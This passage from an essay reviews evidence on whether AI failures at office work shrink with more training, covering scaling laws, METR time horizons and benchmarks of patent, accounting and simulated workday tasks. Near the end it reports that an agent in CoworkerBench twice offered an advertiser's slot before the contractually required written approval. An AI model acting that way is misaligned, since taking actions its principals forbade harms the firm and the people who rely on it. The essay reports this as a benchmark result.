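Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil quantified a similar idea in their 2025 essay *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which at five minutes each comes to less than six years of human work. They guessed that models would need roughly 10,000 years' worth of varied tasks before reinforcement learning produced broad abilities, as pretraining had. Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments, so they have a financial interest in the answer.

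In May 2025, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both then at Anthropic, made the more modest claim to Patel that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work if companies collected enough of the right data. This could be true even if models never generalise well, because a company can collect examples of nearly everything that comes up in an ordinary job.

Some remedies don't involve training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, credits the harness with letting a model apply the knowledge it gained in training. If a bookkeeping agent enters an invoice twice, its developer can fix this without a new discovery about learning, either by adding practice ledgers with duplicates to the training data or by making the harness search for the invoice number before posting.

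Small improvements can also have large effects on long jobs. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, independently of the other steps. It then has an even chance of finishing a job of about $0.69/\varepsilon$ steps. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles that length from 69 steps to 138. Yann Dubois, who works on the later stages of training at OpenAI, gave a similar explanation in an interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*). He said that progress seems sudden because reliability crossed the threshold at which the tools become useful in practice.

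### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Confidence in more training goes back to two regularities in pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, found that average surprisal, or loss, fell smoothly as models, data and computing power grew. The loss followed a power law in each of the three, so every tenfold increase in a given one cut the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the number of adjustable weights, for example, cut it by about 5%.

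Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in 2022 after training more than 400 models. They concluded that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they used. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights but had used less than a quarter of the text, for about the same computing power. They fitted this formula:

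$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because the data is finite. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$, with loss measured in natural-logarithm units instead of bits.

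The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to two imaginary successors, each ten times larger than the last and trained on ten times as much text. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so each model takes about a hundred times as much as the one before. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the actual next token.

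| Weights | Tokens | Relative computing power | Model penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 14.4% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 | 16.3% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 | 17.3% |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.123 and the second by 0.061. No amount of further scaling would raise the typical probability above 18.5%. Besiroglu and others refitted the formula in 2024 and got somewhat different constants, including an $E$ of about 1.82, so the table is more reliable for the shape of the curve than for the exact losses.

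The gains in usefulness from more training don't have to shrink just because the reductions in loss do. Lowering the loss by the last few hundredths may enable a model to follow a long contract. But scaling laws predict only loss, so people have to test a model with a given loss to find out what it can do.

### The break in 2026

The formula implies that progress should slow unless spending on training grows enormously or the methods improve. But OpenAI's record shows progress speeding up. Cotra and Denain calculated that loss on the company's held-out code has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as in the years before. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year, in relative terms, and now rises by about 17%.

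Pachocki published the record because he thinks progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI generally. Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper, answered in December with Anthropic's curve, which also slopes downwards.

The chart has dates along the bottom, and Raschka would like to see the same plot against computing power. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from scale and how much from better methods. On the 2022 curve, a model at Chinchilla's level would need several hundred times the computing power to lower its loss by 0.156, as OpenAI now does in a year. Code has its own constants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that scale alone did not produce the drop.

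gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model nicknamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power that it already had, the result would be a steep but temporary fall. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that METR should have considered it. There is also a technical worry. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. That could distort the early part of the curve, though hardly the drop in 2026.

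gw's explanation is compatible with the view that failures recede with more training, but it complicates the claim that no new ideas are needed. Two years of research presumably included changes in how the networks learn from data. Whether any of them was "fundamental" in Bouchard's sense is impossible to judge from outside, since OpenAI has not described them in enough detail.

### Why lower loss matters, and what it leaves out

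Loss on held-out text is evidence of generalisation because a model can't lower it by reciting its training examples. The model has to learn regularities that also hold in text it hasn't read. Weights & Biases, which makes machine learning tools, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team treated pretraining as compression and reasoned that a model that predicts unseen data well must have found some structure in the world that produced the data.

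For example, suppose a model has to predict the six-digit total of a column of figures in a ledger it has never seen, with one token for each digit. A model that can't add has to spread its probability over ten digits each time, so its loss is about 3.3 bits per digit, or 20 bits for the total. A model that has learned to add has almost no loss. It couldn't have memorised the answer, because nobody had published that column before.

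The same example shows why loss is a poor guide to performance at a job. If one token in 10,000 is a digit of such a total, learning to add lowers the average loss by only 0.0003 bits. A model could lower its loss far more by predicting programmers' variable names better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, said in response to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

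The test also doesn't require the model to act. It gives the model the true text at every step, so a wrong guess doesn't affect the next one. When an agent makes a mistake, its later steps build on it. If it posts an invoice to the wrong account on Monday, the ledger it reconciles on Friday will be wrong.

Models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general capability scale as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two broader measures of capability stayed on theirs. To explain this, METR's researchers hypothesise that some models make better use than others of the chance to write at greater length, according to a summary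 of their note in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is closer to practical work because the model has to complete a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model would succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

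METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success, $h$ is its 50% horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $k = 1$ and the horizon is eight hours, the agent succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of two hours or less.

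GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied on the rest. Random slips at a constant rate would not produce this pattern. On many tasks the model lacked something specific, so whether the failures recede depends on whether later models keep acquiring what earlier ones lacked.

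So far, the failures have receded with more training. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information and puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

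The trend has held up in some checks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI systems, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which if anything makes the later progress more impressive.

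The models are also becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and by May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks is expensive. Timing three experts on each of thirty week-long tasks would take 3,600 hours of skilled labour, and some of the experts would give up. The November update relies partly on estimated times for its longest tasks.

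A program also can't grade much of the work that matters, so METR added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were graded "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The failures seem to be receding here too, though more slowly and from a worse starting point.

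METR's main tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and mostly involve software, so the fair human comparison is a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who has kept the firm's books for ten years. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people grade the whole result than when an automatic check does. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' code changes that had passed automatic tests.

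Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares popular extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026, so the real delay would be longer and may be increasing. The comparison undermines forecasts that use METR's chart as a timetable for office work. It is weaker evidence against the claim that failures recede, since OpenAI's internal horizon did grow. More direct tests of that claim are the trend in acceptance rates that MIT researchers have measured on text tasks from real jobs, and the Remote Labor Index, which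 tests agents on whole freelance projects.

### Ord's estimate of the cost

Even if more training works, it may become too expensive. Bouchard relies on Toby Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which compared OpenAI's published charts of how much its early reasoning models gained from more reinforcement learning and from more time to think before answering. The same improvement took about twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning as in thinking time. Earlier estimates had equated a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, with a thousandfold increase in thinking time. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, so by this reckoning reinforcement learning would need six, a millionfold increase, to match one generation of pretraining.

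Scaling up reinforcement learning was nevertheless cheap at first because companies had done so little of it. If it accounts for 1% of the cost of training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it accounts for half, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Bouchard cites Ord's calculation that scaling it up by the same factor again would take five times the world's annual electricity generation and a million new data centres.

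Ord's slope is uncertain because it comes from a few early models and mostly from competition mathematics. The main objection to the estimate, though, is that it assumes a fixed method. Since October 2025, time horizons have grown from hours to about a working week without a fivefold increase in the world's electricity supply. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, in which METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no strong diminishing returns.

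In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist draws a different lesson from much the same data. The thread points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, but only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Perhaps each speed-up came when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the effect Ord describes may not have had time to appear, because the speed-up would fade only once companies could no longer afford to scale up reinforcement learning further. The resumed progress in pretraining gives companies another way to improve their models, but they may need better methods as well as more money.

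### The supply of text

The amount of text in existence limits pretraining. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

The limited supply of text matters less than one might expect under the 2022 formula. With 300 trillion tokens, the data penalty is only 0.036, so a large enough model could get very close to the minimum loss before the text ran out. That calculation extends the formula far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, so it should not carry much weight. Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating the same data up to four times was almost as good as using new data. Reinforcement learning also generates new data to train on, provided that someone has built the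 tasks.

Office work has a different shortage, of records of the work itself, which neither training repeatedly on web text nor using a bigger network will supply. Companies buy practice environments instead, which again raises Bouchard's complaint that this is training and not generalisation.

### Coverage without generalisation

The complaint is that developers keep extending training to cover whatever people test, while models get no better at handling anything else. Rising scores on tests that resemble the training tasks can't disprove this. Epoch AI has found some evidence for the complaint. Around the arrival of reasoning models, progress accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It did not accelerate on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. One possible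 explanation, Epoch AI suggests, is that companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these.

But scores on WeirdML kept rising along a straight line, so models were improving at something their developers had apparently not concentrated on. Falling loss on OpenAI's unpublished code also counts against the extreme form of the complaint, since nobody trained the models on that sample. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because programmers at OpenAI presumably write code much like other people's. The evidence so far fits large gains on tasks similar to the practice tasks and smaller gains on less similar ones. Transfer experiments, which train a model on some kinds of task and test it on others, can measure how quickly the gains shrink as tasks become less similar.

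For an employer, whether practice in one occupation helps with others affects mainly the price. Even if it didn't help at all, the 10,000 years of tasks that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil had in mind would provide about eleven years for each of the roughly 900 occupations in the US government's classification.

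## How well models do single text tasks from real jobs

About seven weeks before Bouchard's essay appeared, FutureTech, a research group at MIT, started collecting workers' ratings of how well models do tasks from their jobs. This experiment was much like the one for which Bouchard predicted a flat line at zero.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took their tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 of 18,786 tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote cases of each task, each about 150 words long and containing everything needed for an answer. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks. The researchers tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and limited each answer to 700 words.

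The graders were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first confirmed that a case was realistic and typical of the job, then rated five models' answers to it without being told that AI had written them. They gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, judging each answer as they thought a manager would. A rating of 1 to 3 meant the answer had to be completely or mostly redone, and 4 to 6 meant it needed editing. A manager could use an answer rated 7 or higher without changes. A 7 was just good enough, an 8 was as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 was better than an average worker's.

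Across all models and tasks, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Legal work had the lowest acceptance rate, 49.8%, though this was based on only 600 ratings. The rate was 55.6% for computing and for business and financial operations, and 63.9% for office and administrative support. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest rate, 69.0%, but the study covers only the paperwork and advice in that category, not the repairs.

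Models therefore succeed some of the time, at least on short written tasks. But two in five answers weren't usable, even though each case included all the information needed. The failures described in Bouchard's first assertion did occur in the models of 2023 to 2025.

### Task length, size and age

Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the ratings. If $p$ is the chance that an answer scores at least 7 and $T$ is the time in minutes that the task would take a person, then

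$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10}T .$$

The curve falls slowly, from a success rate of 68% for 10-minute tasks to 62% for 100-minute tasks and 55% for 1,000-minute tasks, which take about two working days. When the researchers fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, which come mostly from software tasks, the slope was four times as steep. A curve with that slope and the same 62% at 100 minutes would fall from 83% at 10 minutes to 35% at 1,000.

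A time horizon means very little when the curve is this flat. The formula gives a 50% success rate at about 6,000 minutes, which would mean that the average model in this rather old collection has a horizon of 100 hours. That is implausible, given that GPT-5's horizon on METR's tasks is little more than two hours. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the feasible task length doubled every 2.7 months, but they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, because a tiny improvement moves the 50% point a long way along a flat curve.

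The curve may be so flat because office writing has fewer steps in which a single mistake ruins everything after it. The study's design may also contribute. A task that takes a person two days probably includes finding documents and talking to colleagues, but the model didn't have to do either because the case included the results in 150 words. Graders may have estimated the time for the whole job while marking only the written part. Random errors in their estimates would also flatten the curve, but the researchers calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR's results.

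The study also separates the effect of a model's size from that of its age. Models with more than 100 billion weights did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount at every length, even after controlling for size. Whatever else developers changed between 2023 and 2025 therefore helped with long tasks in a way that size alone did not. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training, perhaps reinforcement learning, to combine the parts of a long task.

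### From 60% to 2030

The best models of the second quarter of 2024 succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was just above 70%. Over that period, the failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length.

Suppose that failures go on halving at this pace from 30% in the third quarter of 2025. Five years later they will be between

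$$0.30 \times 2^{-5/2.2} \approx 0.06 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.30 \times 2^{-5/2.8} \approx 0.09 ,$$

which means a success rate of 91% to 94%. Mertens and colleagues use their full curve and get 88% to 97% for 2030, with the lower figure for the longest tasks. For work as good as an average person's they get 85% to 96%. The same arithmetic puts the best models of December 2026 at a little under 80% on tasks of an hour and a half.

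The researchers call their projection an upper bound, since computing power may become too expensive to keep growing as it has. However, the newest models they studied date from August 2025, before the faster progress that METR measured at the AI companies. The projection could easily underestimate progress in 2026 and overestimate it by 2029. It also applies to each answer separately. If someone needs twenty answers in a day, each with a 92% chance of being usable, and failures are independent, all twenty will be usable on about one day in five.

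The 60% figure has other limits. GPT-4 screened out tasks that a model seemed unlikely to help with, so the figure doesn't describe whole occupations. The study also deliberately excluded cases that require opening a file or asking a colleague. The ratings came from employees imagining a manager's view rather than from managers who had to send the letter out under the firm's name.

The biggest gap is that nobody rated human answers the same way. Raters compared the models with an average worker they imagined, and some real workers' answers would surely have scored below 7 too. Without knowing how many, we can't say whether 60% is far below the human rate or fairly close to it.

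### Against professionals, blind

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, has a human baseline. It consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average and call for a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or similar product. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional.

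In the original results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons with real work by experienced people. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The top score had risen by 37.3 percentage points.

Two equally good professionals would each win or tie more than half of their comparisons, because a tie counts for both. If a tenth were ties, each would score 55%. A score of 84.9% is far above that, but it doesn't measure how often a client would accept the work. A grader has to choose even when both reports contain an error that would make a client send them back, and a model that usually writes the better report may still occasionally make a mistake that no professional would.

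The appearance of the work may also matter. The early results varied with file format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1 beat the professionals on 48% of the slide decks and 45% of the spreadsheets, but on only 14% of the plain-text tasks. GPT-5 beat them on 22% of the plain-text tasks. This is odd if models become good at a task by training on plenty of text. Perhaps layout swayed some graders in the formats that had it, or perhaps experienced professionals write better than those models did.

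OpenAI's main announcements have not included a newer comparison with people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from July, reports only an Elo rating, a chess-style score that ranks models against each other on the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 254 points above GPT-5.5, so graders should prefer its work about 81% of the time. OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra has no GDPval score. By November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the fixed point of its scale rather than a human professional. Models have clearly improved at these tasks since April, but these rankings don't show how they now compare with people.

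### Patent work

The MIT study and GDPval average over many kinds of work, which can hide a field where models nearly always fail. Patent practice is a good place to look for such a field because patent offices publish patents and much of the correspondence about them, and the basic rules change slowly.

*PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 510 cases built from patent records, official decisions and professional work materials. The researchers, who work for the patent software company PatSnap, ran the models in four harnesses with access to a commercial patent search service. The best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Hermes, averaged 38.4 out of 100 over eight kinds of task. The table gives the best result that any combination achieved on each kind.

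| Task | What the score measures | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an application | Drafts that reach 80 out of 100 on experts' criteria | 76.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Translation | Closeness to reference translations and required terms | 71.5 | GLM-5.3 |
| Matching claims to evidence | Agreement with experts' feature-by-feature comparison | 55.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Finding grounds to invalidate a patent | Share of the documents cited in the official decision | 55.0 | Claude Opus 5 |
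| Checking whether a product infringes | Cases with every infringed patent found and marked high risk | 55.0 | Three models tied |
| Checking whether an invention is new | Share of the earlier patents that examiners cited | 42.3 | GLM-5.3 |
| Answering an examiner's objections | Responses that reach 80 out of 100 on experts' criteria | 22.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Checking a product's appearance | Cases with every relevant design found and marked high risk | 1.3 | Qwen3.8-Max |

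The answers to examiners are the most informative, because they involve only text and the law behind them is public. Of the 27 combinations of model and harness, 21 produced no acceptable response to any of the 40 cases. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, GPT-5.6 Sol finished every case and scored 85.8 for completeness and compliance with the formal rules. It scored only 31.6 for understanding the case and choosing a strategy, and 35.5 for the substance of its arguments, though an inventor reading its letters might well think them competent.

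The drafts have a similar weakness. Every model got full marks for the form of the specification, the part that describes the invention. The models also wrote dependent claims, which are narrower versions of the main claim that still protect the owner if a court strikes the main claim down. But these claims often added nothing worth protecting, and scores for this criterion ranged from 41 to 53.

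Some of the low scores have little to do with patents. Claude Opus 5 averaged 38.4 in the Hermes harness but 24.4 in OpenClaw, where only 22.5% of its searches for earlier inventions delivered a result that the researchers could evaluate. They scored every failed delivery as zero. A language model graded the drafts and responses using criteria that experts had reviewed.

Hu and colleagues give no scores for patent attorneys or examiners on the same cases, and we can't assume they would score 100. For the novelty searches, they merged the citations of examiners at several patent offices, so an examiner at any one office might also have missed many of them. The pass mark for the letters is easier to interpret because the experts set it at the level of a usable response. Most patent agents presumably reach that level most of the time, since they would otherwise lose clients. The models tested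 date from shortly before GPT-6 Astra. On this evidence, leading models still failed at text-rich, fairly stable work in 2026.

### Bookkeeping

GPT-4 could already pass accounting exams in 2023, averaging 85.1% across four sets of American papers when researchers first gave it ten worked examples. Models still appear to do best on short exercises. *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), published by the accounting software vendor DualEntry, has 101 of them, such as calculating January's share of a $12,000 annual insurance premium. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 91.1% of the tasks in at least two of three runs, and 86.1% in all three.

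DualEntry gives no human score. Its ranking is also a little strange, since GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, got 78.2% while the small and cheap GLM-5.3 Flash got 88.1%. With only 101 tasks, the ten-point gap could be partly luck, and the fixed answer format may suit some models better.

Another vendor, Digits, did test people in *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*. It had general-purpose models and outsourced accountants sort the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses into accounts, and a panel of accountants determined the right answers. Five models did better than the outsourced accountants. The best got 81%, or 87% with extra instructions and tools. Digits doesn't give the accountants' score, but it must have been below 81%. Digits has an interest in promoting its own product, which got 97.8%, but it has no obvious reason to flatter general-purpose models.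 The result also shows that people put many transactions in the wrong account when they don't know the business.

Closing a month's books is much harder. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) uses ten fictional companies, each with accounting software, spreadsheets, PDFs and deliberate contradictions between files. Mercor, which recruits experts to create and grade tasks for AI models, made the test with Ramp, which sells finance software. Forty-two accounting experts wrote 160 tasks, such as reconciling two accounts or posting a supplier's bills. On average, a task requires seven or eight files and is graded on about 14 criteria.

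In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria, the best score of nine models. Each model attempted every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1, from Meta, completely solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once, and no model did better. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most consistent model, solved 2.6% of the tasks, about four, on all eight attempts.

The 2.6% probably makes the models look less reliable than they are. Another language model marked the answers, and a comparison with human graders showed that it wrongly rejected 21 of 820 criteria that an answer had met, an error rate of 2.6% per criterion. A complete solution has to meet every criterion, so on a task with ten criteria, the median, a flawless answer would pass about 77% of the time. Eight flawless answers in a row would all pass about 13% of the time if the judge's mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, since a badly worded criterion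 will tend to cause the same mistake every time, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

But marking errors can't explain most of the failures. In *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, Mercor's summary of the results, Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) report that for 58% of the tasks, none of the 72 attempts at each fully succeeded. With help from accounting experts, they classified 74 failures from a sample of poor attempts by the three best models, and attributed 53 to reasoning. In a typical case, the model noticed a discrepancy early but left it out of the final journal entry. A harness designed for accounting raised the average score by only 1.2 percentage points.

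The leaderboard doesn't include a score for a human accountant. Experts wrote a reference answer to every task, which scores 100% by definition, but that doesn't show how a bookkeeper would score while busy with other clients. A bookkeeper who met only 56% of the requirements would soon lose clients, so it seems safe to say that the models fell short of professional standards here. We can't tell from the published scores how far short they fell.

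Tax advice has the same mixture of public rules and private facts. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, describes a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly worked out that on either date she could exclude up to $250,000 of her gain from tax. It didn't warn her, as a good adviser would have without being asked, that she would lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past August 2027, because she must have lived in the flat for two of the five years before the sale. The agent had clearly applied this rule, and it had the date she moved out.

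### Customer support

Customer support was one of the first office jobs where economists measured the effect of a language model. In *Generative AI at Work* (working paper 2023, journal article 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 support agents at a software company as it introduced an assistant based on GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents gained little speed and lost a little quality.

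The study has an excellent human baseline, the same kind of agent working without the assistant. It shows that an early model could pass on what good agents do in common situations. But because the agents using the assistant could ignore its bad suggestions, the study can't show how often the model would have failed alone.

Companies have since let models answer customers directly. The payments firm Klarna announced in 2024 that its assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer chats. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began hiring people again but kept the assistant. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs that summer after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks and apologised. By contrast, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025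 that AI had let the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

These accounts are hard to compare because firms tend to publish the number of conversations a bot has handled, which includes customers who gave up, and seldom check a random sample of its answers against those of staff. The reversals show that managers misjudged what the bots could replace, but we can't tell from them whether the bots got routine questions wrong or the remaining questions were harder than expected.

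Open Magazine's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 98% on Tau2-bench Telecom, a test of telephone-company support. The agent has to solve a technical problem with a simulated customer, who must carry out some of the steps. There is no human score for comparison, and real customers are less orderly than simulated ones. Even so, the score shows that an AI system can now follow a written support procedure in simulation with very few failures.

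### When and where to vote

Chatbots make mistakes on questions about voting, which seem ideal for them because officials publish the answers and want people to find them. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on the practical details of voting. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR reported the results in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*.

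Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers. There is no comparable error rate for election office staff.

The test doesn't fit Bouchard's claim perfectly, because voting isn't quite a stable task. The procedure hardly changes, but deadlines move with every election and legislatures change the rules on postal ballots and identification. A chatbot that gives the 2024 deadline for a later election is wrong because of distribution shift over time. In the patent letters, by contrast, the models wrote poor arguments even though the law had barely changed. The voting error is also easier to fix, since a chatbot can look up the current deadline on the election office's website before it answers.

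## How well agents do whole projects and working days

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 give an agent a whole freelance project or day of desk work, because a mistake in a job can do more damage than a single wrong answer that somebody reads before acting on it. Tasks in a job depend on one another, and a customer may act on an email before anyone at the firm has checked it.

### A day without a mistake

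*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) puts agents through 56 simulated nine-hour workdays. Each company has nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent has routine duties, some of which it must work out for itself, and runs a project across departments, parts of which only its colleagues can do. Meanwhile, new events change what is urgent. A program checks the results, the deadlines and whether the agent did anything prohibited. A day counts as solved only if the agent fulfilled every duty and did nothing prohibited.

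In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models solved 11 or fewer (under 20%).

The all-or-nothing rule turns modest differences in reliability into large differences in score. Suppose a day consists of ten duties and mistakes are independent. An agent that gets each duty right 96.4% of the time solves 69% of its days, while one that gets each right 85% of the time solves only 20%:

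$$0.964^{10}\approx 0.69,\qquad 0.85^{10}\approx 0.20 .$$

So a model near the bottom of the ranking may still do most of each day's work correctly. That doesn't help an employer much, because the employer still has to find the mistakes.

Dealing with other people seems to cause more of these failures than the paperwork does. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the paperwork easy in *CoworkerBench*, with tasks such as updating a schedule or sending an email. They argue that models now approach or beat professionals on technical tasks, and cite an October 2026 comparison by Mercor in which AI outperformed junior accountants. They simulated 100 workdays across 60 occupations. The agent starts with a position, an address and a folder of the material any newcomer would get. Another language model plays the colleagues, who have their own goals and may press the agent, withhold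 information or refuse to help. In ORGWorld, the colleagues follow prepared lines instead.

In one of the tasks, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The contract with the show's advertiser, which is in the agent's files, forbids offering a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra attempted the task three times, passing every check on one attempt and offering the slot too early on the other two. It tried to withdraw one of the early offers, but the advertiser already had the email.

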